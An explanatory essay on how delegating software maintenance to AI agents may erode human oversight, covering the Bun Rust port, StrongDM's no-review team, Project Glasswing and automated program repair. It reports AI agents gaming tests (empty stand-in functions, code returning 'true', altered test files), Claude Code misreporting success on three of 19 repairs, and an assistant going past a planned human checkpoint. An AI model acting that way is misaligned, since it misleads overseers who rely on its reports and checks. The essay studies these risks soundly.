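# Loss of human oversight when AI systems maintain the software that AI depends on

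## Software maintenance and what human oversight of it means

Software maintenance means changing a program after its release. Programmers fix defects, close security holes, adapt the program to new hardware and tidy its code to make later changes easier. Almost all software ships with defects, and the machines and programs around it keep changing, so maintenance continues as long as anyone uses the program.

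AI systems run on software that needs maintenance like any other, and they have begun to do some of it themselves. The Linux kernel is the core program of the operating system on most servers. Linus Torvalds, who created it and still makes the final decision on what enters it, wrote in November 2026 that AI fixes had driven much of the latest batch of changes. He added that he would stop pointing this out because people could "take it for granted", according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*. What people might lose as AI takes on this work depends on the steps a fix goes through before it reaches a running machine.

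### One defect, from crash to deployment

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud began returning errors to customers around the world because of a null pointer, a very common programming defect. A pointer holds the address of some data in memory. When there is no data, the pointer is null, and a program that tries to read through it crashes. Programmers prevent this with a null check, a line of code that tests whether the data exists before the program uses it. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the Google customer Ventrata, reprints Google's incident report, which gives the full sequence of events.

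On 29 May, Google's engineers added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks each incoming request against the customer's quota and permissions. The new code didn't properly handle missing data. They released it region by region without trouble because no policy had yet triggered the faulty lines. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Copies reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing and restarting repeatedly.

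Maintenance starts with finding the defect. In this case that took no effort, and engineers were working on it within two minutes. More often a user complains, a test fails, or someone goes looking for flaws. Locating the cause is harder, because a crash shows where the program failed but not why. Here the blank fields came from one place and the missing check was in another, and Google's engineers connected the two within ten minutes. They then used an off-switch that had shipped with the feature, and it took effect everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. An off-switch stops the harm but doesn't remove the defect from the code.

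Removing the defect takes a patch, a change to the program's code. For a missing null check the patch can be tiny. In outline:

```
if the policy's limit is blank:
    record the problem
    let the request through
```

The third line involves a choice about what the program does when a policy is blank. It could refuse the request, which protects the quota but cuts off the customer, or let the request through. After the crash, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests still go through when a check breaks. A person can't tell which choice is right from the crash alone, without knowing what the quota check is for.

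The next step is testing. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here the author would write a test that supplies a blank policy and rerun the older tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and nobody had tried a blank policy before the rollout.

On GitHub, which hosts code for many projects, the author then opens a pull request to submit the proposed change for review before it enters the official code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it gathers the changed lines, the results of automated checks and the discussion in one place. A maintainer, a person with authority to decide which changes enter the project's official code, merges the proposal (makes it part of that code) or closes it. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent opened a pull request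 to speed up Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it later that day because an agent had submitted it, according to LWN's *Leading items*.

Merging a patch changes the official code but not the copies already running on machines. To update those, the project has to publish a release, which is a packaged version that includes the patch, and the people who run the software have to deploy (install) it. The Linux kernel has a major release every two or three months, with smaller updates in between for significant bugs, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*. An application built from many open-source components takes even longer to fix, because each component needs its own patch and release, one after the other.

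### The layers under an AI system

The quota checker is one of many programs that have to work before a chatbot can answer a question. These are the layers of software, roughly from the bottom up.

| Layer | What it does | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | Shares out processor time, memory and devices among programs | Mostly company employees, in the case of Linux |
| Compilers | Translate source code into machine instructions | Open communities around GCC and LLVM, including many engineers on chip makers' payrolls |
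| Language runtimes | Run programs written in languages such as Python | Volunteers and sponsored developers; Nvidia for CUDA, the software that runs code on its chips |
| Open-source libraries | Supply ready-made functions such as encryption or networking | Volunteers in many cases, companies and foundations in others |
| Machine-learning frameworks | Do the arithmetic that trains and runs a model | A foundation and its member companies for PyTorch; Google for JAX |
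| Build and deployment pipelines | Check merged code, package it and install it | Each company for its own, often on services such as GitHub or GitLab |
| Training, evaluation and monitoring tools | Train models, measure what they can do and watch how they behave | AI laboratories, largely in private; outside evaluators for some tools |

The best records of who maintains this software are for the Linux kernel. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts 14,344 patches in the February 2026 release, from 2,141 developers working for at least 227 employers. Intel's staff wrote 11.1 percent of the patches and Google's wrote 7.7 percent. People known to have no employer for this work wrote 3.9 percent, and another 9.8 percent came from people whose employer is unknown, so volunteers wrote only a small minority of the patches. Google and Meta, which also build AI models, are large contributors.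 Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the twenty most active employers, though their models presumably run on the kernel.

No single person oversees all this, and nobody did before AI arrived. Only Torvalds can merge patches into the main kernel, but of more than 9,500 patches in one earlier release, he picked only 112 himself. The rest came up through what kernel developers call a chain of trust. Torvalds relies on the maintainers of parts such as the networking and video code, and they rely on others below them. Of the patches Corbet counted, 56 percent carried a tag naming a reviewer. A patch without the tag may still have had a careful reader, since maintainers have to sign off on the patches they accept. The right baseline for measuring any loss of oversight is therefore a network of people who each understand part of the software.

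In places, that network depends on only a few people. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code, gave up much of his reviewing in November 2026 and partly blamed a rising share of poor AI-written patches. He had complained a month earlier that a project is killed by a thousand such submissions that "2 or 3 people have to do something with", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. About 300 newcomers contribute to each release, but Corbet found that 36 percent of those who first contributed between 2019 and mid-2022 never contributed to a second one.

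Many libraries further upstream have far less money. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery that compares the 2024 income of two foundations. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, the paper's example for projects that run on volunteer labour and sponsorship, took in about $2.4 million. An AI agent that finds and fixes security holes clearly helps a project that has nobody paid to do repairs. Google's CodeMender contributed 72 such fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

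Defects at the top of the stack can go unnoticed. Suppose the three-line patch above went into a monitor that flags dangerous requests to a model, rather than into a quota checker. The crash would stop, the tests would pass, and every request with a blank field would go through unexamined.

### Oversight as a set of abilities

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI laboratories that let coding agents change the laboratories' internal systems. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" AI-made changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. Human oversight therefore means that people can reliably do all four within that time. This definition also applies fairly easily to the shared software on which those internal systems depend. The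 paper analyses a generic laboratory reconstructed from public documents, so it shows how controls might fail but not how often they do.

Other writers define oversight by what people do. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on programming tools, it involves monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risks. A person can do both diligently and still act too late or not understand what they are looking at, so it seems better to define oversight by what people are able to do before a deadline. That definition should also include the ability to repair the software without AI. People can lose any one of these abilities while keeping others.

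Constraining an agent means limiting in advance what it may change. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that projects can set rules that disable the merge button until another collaborator has approved the change and the required checks have passed. Without such a rule, anyone with write access can complete a merge, so an agent with that access can merge its own work. People could still read every change afterwards and undo it.

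An audit is an examination after which a person can say what a change does and why it is right. Many projects already require something close to this. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 open-source policies on AI require a human in the loop. The policy for uv, a tool for managing Python packages, asks for a human "who understands the work produced by AI". But a reviewer can look at the null check, see that the tests pass and approve it without having decided whether a blank policy should let requests through. That approval satisfies the merge rule, and the change is easy to undo, but the reviewer has not audited it. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. The sample is small, and the survey recorded concerns rather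 than measured losses.

GitHub lets people revert a merged pull request, which restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did in the meantime. If a patch changes the format in which a program stores its records, then after a week the old version cannot read that week's data, however well everyone understood the patch when they approved it. Google's outage involved a mild form of this problem. The off-switch was in place everywhere within 40 minutes, but in one large region the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

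To halt a change, a person has to intervene before the agent finishes it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an account of building a grading system with a coding assistant, describes how such an assistant can complete and record a series of divergent changes before the planned human checkpoint. The developers had stated the checkpoint as a preference without enforcing it, and the assistant went past it. The grading system itself, by contrast, forces a human to accept or override every AI grade. The changes remained in the project's history, where anyone could read or undo them, but the developers had lost the chance to stop them midway.

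Carlucci and colleagues' list does not include the ability to repair software without AI. A team could have everything on the list, and so be able to block a bad patch, explain it, revert it and stop the agent, yet still be unable to write a good patch when the agent is unavailable. The Google outage briefly left some programmers without AI tools. It took down the AI coding tools Cursor and Replit, according to Dataconomy's *why your apps all broke at once today* (2025), and OpenAI reported trouble with log-ins to its services. GitLab's code-hosting service was disrupted for two hours and 56 minutes, according to the company's *Incident Review* (2025). A programmer with a text editor and a copy of the code could still work, so the outage is evidence that AI tools can fail together with the infrastructure they help to maintain, but not that programmers had forgotten how to fix bugs themselves.

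People might also remain able to repair software after they can no longer audit it. A practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) had given up on understanding code line by line and asked instead that systems stay diagnosable and reconstructable on demand, with the help of logs and visualisations. If that works, people could repair code that none of them had audited. But the interview only records what the practitioner requires of such systems and does not show that people can repair them under pressure.

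### The worry, and two others that resemble it

The worry is that these losses could accumulate. As AI systems take on more of the fixing, patches would arrive faster than people can understand them, and people would approve them anyway because the tests pass and the patches are mostly good. Those who could once have written the fixes would get less practice, and some would leave. After enough years, nobody could explain the structure of much of the software that AI systems run on, and only AI could safely change it, while the AI making the changes would run on that same software. If a defect common to many systems then appeared, or the AI itself stopped working, the people responsible could neither find the problem nor fix it. Whether this could contribute to a catastrophe depends on a chain of further premises, each open to dispute.

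Losing oversight of software maintenance is a different problem from AI writing buggy new software, though people often confuse the two. Better models or more tests would address the bugs, but the worry about maintenance would remain even if every patch were correct. Good patches may even make it worse, since a reviewer who hasn't caught a mistake in months has little reason to keep looking. The two problems are connected in practice, because buggy new code creates more maintenance and so more pressure to delegate it.

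The other related concern is that an AI system will evade its operators' controls and act against their wishes. Delegated maintenance can weaken oversight even when the agent fixes only what people ask it to fix, because people may stop understanding the changes they approve. Unaudited software would also make it easier for an AI system to evade control, so the first problem could worsen the second. The two still require separate evidence. An agent breaking out of its test environment does not show whether kernel maintainers understand the patches they merge, nor does a reviewer's exhaustion show what any model is trying to do.

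## How much maintenance has been handed to AI systems, and why

People can hand over part of a fix and keep the rest. For the missing null check, an AI system could point out the problem and leave a programmer to write the patch, or it could write the patch and leave a maintainer to review it. A second AI system could also do the review. In the fullest handover, the AI writes the patch and deploys it to running machines without anyone reviewing that particular change. These arrangements differ in who decides whether a blank policy should let a request through.

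| Degree of delegation | What people still do | Who decides what a blank policy does |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, a person writes | Write, review and deploy the patch | The programmer |
| AI writes, a person reviews | Read the patch and accept or reject it | The AI, unless the reviewer notices the choice |
| AI writes, AI reviews | Run the process, read samples, approve the result as a whole | The AI, unless a person happens to read that patch |
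| AI writes and deploys, with no review of the individual change | Write the specification and watch how the software behaves | The specification if it covers blank policies, otherwise the AI |

The AI-assisted fixes in the Linux kernel belong in the second row because a maintainer has to sign off on each patch. Google's CodeMender, the agent behind the 72 open-source fixes of 2025, belongs there too. Google DeepMind announced it in October 2025 as an agent that traces a security hole to its cause with debuggers and other analysis tools, writes a patch, and tests it automatically. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the project's maintainers then had to accept it. CodeMender's few patches therefore got more human attention than many patches by human programmers do.

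### What the laboratories' figures measure

The best-known figures come from the AI laboratories. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google stated in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies sell the tools that wrote the code.

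Neither figure measures maintenance. Suppose that in one month an AI system writes a new feature of 9,000 lines while programmers fix 100 bugs with ten lines each. AI has then written 90 percent of the month's lines of code but done none of the maintenance. The figures could just as easily understate AI's share of maintenance, if AI makes most of the small fixes and people write the big features. The two percentages also don't show who reviewed the code, so they don't distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

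Anthropic's other figure, an index published in September 2026, is about research. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work of building the company's next models, as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure how much of the company's server repair AI does, so either could change without the other. Following one large job from start to finish shows more about how delegated maintenance works in practice.

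### The port of Bun

Bun is software that runs programs written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated the part of Bun written in the programming language Zig, roughly four fifths of its code, into another language, Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and has worked for Anthropic since it bought the project in December 2025, so he is writing about his employer's product.

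The port was large-scale maintenance, meant to remove a whole class of bugs. In Zig, programmers must release memory by hand. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early, the program can crash or open a security hole. Sumner's team had been fixing such bugs one at a time. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it, with no other improvements in the meantime. He writes that they would never have done it without AI.

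Sumner began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on three files, he had copies of Claude work on all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy translated the code, two more looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies did not see the translator's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner ran about 50 workflows of this kind over 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the peak. He merged the result on 14 May 2026, adding more than a million lines. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost around $165,000.

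Sumner was the only supervising engineer, and he mostly corrected the process rather than the code. Within two minutes of the full run, agents were using commands that shelved or erased one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for every component to compile, and some agents did this by replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. A supervisor who looked only at the falling count of compiler errors could have mistaken the stand-ins for progress. Agents also began adding long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later this had stopped. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists what a similar project would need: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness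 to spend a lot on an uncertain result.

The main check on the port was Bun's existing test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system it had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the suite passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were actually running. He also read "a lot of the code" next to the original, but for most of it he relied on checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. The port therefore belongs in the third row of the table, even though a person merged it.

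Critics doubted that this was enough. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, some pointed out that the agents had altered tests, which let the Rust version pass. Sumner's statement that nobody skipped or deleted a test doesn't answer that. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks more generally why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to verify a million unreviewed lines of new code.

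A port is easier to check than most changes because the old version shows what the new one should do, and a reviewer can compare the two file by file. Still, by July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and broke because of it, all of which his team had fixed. In one case, a single line of the Zig code both added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. The matching line in Rust looks almost the same, but Rust runs such lines only in the developers' debug version and leaves them out of the version that users get. In the users' version, the file never reached the list, and web pages that should have refreshed themselves during development broke.

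### What happened after the port

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026, according to Sumner, who adds that it started 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, checked this in July by searching the Claude Code program on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust source files and an unreleased Bun version number. So Claude rewrote software that Anthropic's own coding agent depends on, and the company shipped it to users about two months before *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the new version's general release on 20 August.

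Outside users saw gains. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, had struggled with a memory leak and with database connections that froze after a pause. Neither problem came back in its tests of the Rust version. But there were also new faults. In the September update, 1.4.1, Bun's developers fixed at least five regressions that had arrived with 1.4.0, including one that stopped some Mac users from reaching addresses on a company's private network. The release notes don't trace these faults to the port, and 1.4.0 contained many other changes. According to Bun's notes, the next update, 1.4.2, repaired two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported in October that the update after that fixed 166 issues. This looks normal for a busy project. It suggests that AI can carry out a very large maintenance job without breaking the product, at least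 where the tests are this extensive and the supervisor knows the code this well.

It is harder to tell whether people still understand Bun. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code, because the translation kept the structure. That seems plausible for the first few months, while the people who knew the old code are still around and the new code still resembles it. But the agents kept changing the code after the port. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post, long-time user Piirainen counted 15,800 commits (recorded changes) from Bun's bot in the month before the August release, against 790 from Sumner. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as writing that most of the project's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Commit counts don't show how much of this work anyone read. People do still review some of it. A program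 that feeds random input to Bun around the clock passes the bugs it finds to Claude, which submits fixes, and a person reviews each one. By July that had produced only about 15 pull requests, few enough for people to read.

### A team that dropped human code review

Three engineers at StrongDM, which makes access-management and security software, went further than Sumner. In February 2026 they published a charter that forbids people to write or review code. Their AI agents write, test and ship the software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes what the engineers do in place of review. They write specifications and descriptions of how a customer would use the product, and hide the descriptions from the agents that write the code. The software then runs through thousands of these scenarios an hour against working copies of services such as Slack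 and Google Drive. Another AI system judges how often the customer would have got what they needed.

The team hid the scenarios because agents given ordinary tests had written code that simply returned "true", which passed the tests and did nothing. Hiding the scenarios makes this much harder, but it doesn't help with a situation that nobody described, such as a policy with blank fields. According to the Stanford commentary, an AI judge may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

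StrongDM's arrangement falls in the last row of the table, since people judge the finished software by its behaviour and nobody looks at individual changes. It shows that a company selling security products was willing to work this way, but it is thin evidence about maintenance. The team was working on software it had built itself and had used this approach for only about seven months when it published the charter. The commentary gives no failure rates.

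### Project Glasswing and the backlog of security holes

Sumner and the StrongDM engineers chose to delegate, but other maintainers may feel they have to, because AI now finds security holes faster than people can fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and began reporting what it found to their maintainers. Most of this work is the lightest form of delegation, in which the AI finds the problem and someone else writes the patch.

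As of 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities (security holes) to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of those vulnerabilities, according to dashboard text copied to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, the company disclosed about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. The patched share doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of disclosed vulnerabilities without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

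By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the model's findings and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had so far passed only 1,862 of those to maintainers. The other 3,225 reports it sent went to maintainers without this check, in some cases at their request. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, Anthropic writes that security used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities and is now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. Several maintainers had told the company they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

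These numbers come from Anthropic, whose model did the searching, and outsiders have found problems with them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was withholding the details. His complaint came early, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a hole becomes public, and Anthropic has since published details of many findings whose waiting period is over. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has raised more specific doubts. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic had withdrawn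 245 others, which made Garrity question its claim that more than 90 percent of the checked findings were real. Claude had also rated 91.5 percent of the holes as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent of the same holes.

Garrity's objections weaken the claim that thousands of dangerous vulnerabilities remain unpatched. Some of the unpatched reports are probably mistaken, many are less serious than Claude rated them, and others are too recent for anyone to have fixed. Anthropic also admits that it misses some patches that projects release without an announcement. But even by Garrity's own count, 2,096 reported findings are not marked as fixed, compared with 202 that are, and maintainers have to spend time even on reports that turn out to be false.

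According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a finding counts as patched when a fix lands after the report, whether a person or an AI system wrote the fix. The dashboard therefore doesn't show who wrote the patches. Glasswing's numbers measure the pressure on maintainers to delegate, but not how much they have delegated.

### The security case for automated patching

One argument for handing maintenance to AI is that attackers can use AI too. Anthropic expects other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and some of those models may lack safeguards against misuse. A maintainer who ignores a vulnerability report can't assume the vulnerability will stay secret, because someone else may find it with their own model. Attackers are also exploiting disclosed vulnerabilities faster. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the median time from disclosure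 to a working attack was 771 days in 2018 and has fallen sharply since. On this view, a project that waits for a person to write and fully understand each patch leaves its users exposed, including the AI companies, whose own systems rely on much of the same open-source code.

For a library with one unpaid maintainer and forty open reports, the realistic alternative to an AI patch may be no patch at all, rather than the careful expert work that critics tend to use as the comparison. Sumner makes a similar point about Bun, where the alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one by one. If an AI patch fixes a real vulnerability and does no other damage, users are safer even if nobody can explain the patch afterwards. The case for delegation depends heavily on how often AI patches meet both conditions.

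There is some evidence that faster patching is possible. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds security holes and proposes fixes, its business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 holes, about 100 a day. Mozilla found and fixed 271 holes in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. AI does not account for all of this speed. Anthropic says its customers patch faster than open-source projects largely because they are fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Mozilla also has paid staff to do the work. More paid maintainers might close much of the gap without further delegation to AI.

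Anthropic also recommends that users adopt defences that don't depend on any one patch, such as stricter default settings and a second log-in step. These allow more time for a patch but don't remove the flaw, and they do little when the flawed software has to accept input from strangers. So the case for letting AI write security patches seems strong to me, at least for projects that have nobody else to write them. The case for dropping human review is weaker, but the same backlog adds pressure to drop it, because a maintainer who receives twenty finished patches instead of twenty bug reports still has to read them all.

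## How automated program repair works

In automated program repair, a program finds the cause of a defect, writes a patch and tests it. Researchers worked on this for years before language models could write code. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes the task as a search through the pieces of code that might make up a patch. In outline:

```
find the lines most likely to contain the fault
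until the time or the budget runs out:
    write a candidate patch for one of those lines
    apply it to a copy of the program
    if the copy passes every check:
        add the patch to the list
choose one patch from the list and submit it
```

Researchers call these checks the oracle, meaning whatever is used to judge if the program behaves correctly. The oracle is usually a set of tests, but it can also be a written specification, a person's judgment, or an older version of the program, as in the Bun port.

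For the missing null check, a repair program might try one patch that deletes the quota check, another that refuses any request with a blank policy, and a third that allows such requests. All three stop the crash. If an older test covers a customer who has used up their quota, deleting the check makes that test fail, and the program rejects the patch. The other two both pass unless a test specifies what should happen when the policy is blank.

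Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every automated check, and correct if it removes the defect and preserves all other intended behaviour. Here two patches are plausible, and the search cannot distinguish between them. Only one is correct, because Google promised to let such requests through.

### Repair before language models

GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, repairs bugs with a search method modeled on biological evolution. It starts with a program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the tests that pass check features the repair should not break. GenProg makes many variants of the program, each with a small random change, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program. It scores each variant by the tests it passes. It then combines some of the changes from the best variants and mutates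 them again, repeating the process until a variant passes every test.

GenProg builds repairs from code already in the program and never writes new code. This is a reasonable approach to a missing null check, since most large programs contain many null checks. But GenProg can also delete the line that crashes, and if that line is part of a quota check that no test covers, the resulting patch may well remove the check. Qi and colleagues later found that GenProg's scores guided the search no better than chance. This isn't surprising for a crash, because a partial repair scores no higher than no repair.

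Other researchers narrowed the search with constraints. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) describes how SemFix, from 2013, first ranks the suspicious statements and then analyses the program's logic to construct a repair. SemFix works out the value a statement needs for the tests to pass, and builds an expression that gives this value. For the quota checker, it would look for a condition that is true of the blank policy in the failing test and false of the policies in all the others, such as "the limit is blank". In large programs, though, the constraint formulas often become too big to solve.

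Template-based repair applies ready-made fixes to common bugs. For example, one standard template puts a null check around the line that crashes. Templates are fairly accurate on the bugs they fit but can't fix others.

Language models don't need a fixed list of possible changes, and they can use material that the older methods couldn't read, such as a bug report in English, function names, or code comments. If a developer had written in a Service Control comment that a broken quota check must never block customers, a language model could pick the correct one of the two plausible patches. It could also miss or misread the comment, so its patches need an oracle as much as GenProg's did.

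### A coding agent's loop

Early repair systems with language models gave the model a buggy file and asked for a patch. A coding agent handles the whole search for a fix. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it tools, such as one that opens a file and one that runs the tests. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs. The program then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request.

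With the missing null check, the loop might go like this:

1. The agent reads the bug report, which includes the crash message and the name of the function that failed.
2. It searches the code. It opens the function, looks up what calls it, and traces where the policies come from.
3. It reproduces the failure by writing a test with a blank policy and confirming that the program crashes.
4. It edits the function, adding a null check that records the problem and lets the request through.
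5. It runs the new test and all the older ones.
6. If an older test now fails, perhaps because the code that records problems also expects a complete policy, the agent reads the error, revises the patch and runs the tests again.
7. Once the tests pass, it submits the patch with a written description, usually as a pull request.

Most of the effort in automated repair goes into searching and reading code. An agent that Xu and colleagues built made 86 tool calls in one successful repair of Apache Commons Compress, a file-compression library. It used 82 of them to search or read code, two to edit and two to test.

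In the third step, the agent has to decide whether a request with a blank policy should go through, because a test needs an expected result. It then writes a patch that follows the same decision. The patch passes only because it and the test rest on the same guess. A person can settle the question at several points, and doing so early takes less work.

| Step | What a person could do | What record the agent leaves |
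|---|---|---|
| Read the report | State what a blank policy should do | The report and the instructions |
| Search | Point out the relevant file or design document | The searches it ran and the files it opened |
| Reproduce | Check that the new test expects the right result | The test and the crash it produced |
| Edit | Limit in advance which files the agent may change | The changed lines, and abandoned attempts if the tool logs them |
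| Test and revise | Stop the agent if it starts to work around the tests | The commands it ran and their results |
| Submit | Review the patch, then merge or reject it | The patch and the agent's description of it |

Some of these controls are part of the software. Claude Code, for example, checks each action the model requests against a set of permissions before carrying it out, so an operator can bar the model from certain files or the network.

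The agent's log is detailed, and in some ways better than the record a human programmer leaves, since few people write down every file they opened. But it mainly records actions. It can show that the agent read the quota function and then added a check, while the reason for letting requests through may appear only in the agent's own description, if at all. People may not look at the log anyway. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) points out that the standard benchmark for coding agents scores only the final patch, not the tests that the agent ran along the way. A maintainer who receives a pull request likewise sees little beyond the final patch unless someone attaches the log.

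### Fixed pipelines and free-running agents

Some repair systems follow a fixed sequence, and others let the model choose its next step. Agentless, a widely used design, always locates the fault, then writes patches, then validates them. SWE-agent gives the model tools for searching and editing, and the model decides which to use at each step.

Xu and colleagues compared these approaches on 19 vulnerabilities in Java programs. They rebuilt a fixed pipeline, a single agent, and a team of specialised agents that pass work to one another, and ran each with two models. They also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent rather than a patching system. Every system received the source code, an input that crashed the program, and the recent change that introduced the vulnerability. A repair succeeded if the crash stopped and the project's tests passed, so the results count plausible patches.

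| Design | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Several specialised agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 |

The same model repaired between 8 and 16 vulnerabilities depending on the software around it, so the design of that software matters. But with only 19 cases, the difference between 13 and 16 repairs could be due to chance. Claude Code also used many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On one of the Commons Compress vulnerabilities, it used about 217,000 tokens, while the single agent used about 58,000 with the same model.

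Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities. Xu and colleagues ran the full tests and found that in three cases the patched program failed them or Claude Code had changed test files. One case was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A loop was meant to count the colons in a server's address, but every search began at the start, so the loop kept finding the same colon and never ended. Claude Code made one change, concluded that it was enough, and stopped before trying all the inputs that triggered the bug. The team of specialised agents fixed the bug with GPT-5 after 60 calls between agents. Most of the team's other repairs took between five and eight calls.

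A fixed pipeline is easier to oversee in one respect, because a person can read its steps beforehand and know that every patch will go through every check, whereas a free-running agent decides for itself when it has tested enough. But an operator can combine an agent with fixed checks. Xu and colleagues caught the three failures by running a fixed set of tests after the agent had finished, and a project's merge rules can require the same.

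### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of repair without any human involvement was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) analyses the competition using the teams' code and the organisers' database. Taesoo Kim, a co-author of the paper, led the winning team.

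Each team submitted a system that had to run on its own for about 143 hours. The rules "strictly prohibited" human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Each system had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The systems worked on copies of real open-source projects totalling 54 million lines of code, including curl, which transfers data over networks, and systemd, which starts and manages the services on many Linux machines. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in the copies. They modelled most of these on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that no language model could have seen them in training. The systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some challenges and six hours to examine a recent change in others.

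The teams' systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those. On average, a system took 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected this to 63, the number Zhang and colleagues also give. The older figure still appears in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast from that September, and in the paper by Xu and colleagues. With 63 as the total, the systems found 86 percent and patched 68 percent, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The counts of real vulnerabilities also differ. Zhang and colleagues list 25 found and 12 patched, perhaps because they worked from fuller records.

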